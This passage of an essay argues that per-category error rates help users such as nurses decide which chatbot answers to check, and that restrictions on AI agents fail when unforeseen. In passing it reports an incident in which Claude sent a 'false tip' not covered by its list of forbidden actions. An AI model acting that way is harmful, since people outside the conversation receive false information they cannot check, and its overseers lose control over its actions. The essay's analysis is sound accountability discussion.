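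The argument is persuasive about explanations of individual answers. A nurse who doubts the chatbot's tablet count is safer recounting the tablets than reading its explanation of the count. For ordinary users, this part of the aim therefore fails at present, at least where an answer is easy to check.

This argument is weaker against reliability figures, because people have to decide what to check. The hospital's chatbot made 9 errors in its 900 written answers and 20 in its 100 answers about photographs. If each check takes a minute and reveals any error, checking everything takes nearly 17 hours and finds all 29 errors. Checking only the answers about photographs takes 1 hour 40 minutes and finds 20. The nurses can make that choice only if someone has reported the two error rates separately.

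Restrictions are necessary too, but they work only if someone foresees what to restrict. Anthropic had given Claude a list of forbidden actions, but the list did not cover the false tip. Cutting agents off from the internet would have prevented both incidents, but an agent that books hospital appointments has to send forms to people. Those people did not choose the restrictions and cannot check the agent's work before it reaches them. They still need to know that a machine sent the form, which organisation is responsible and how to reach a person there.
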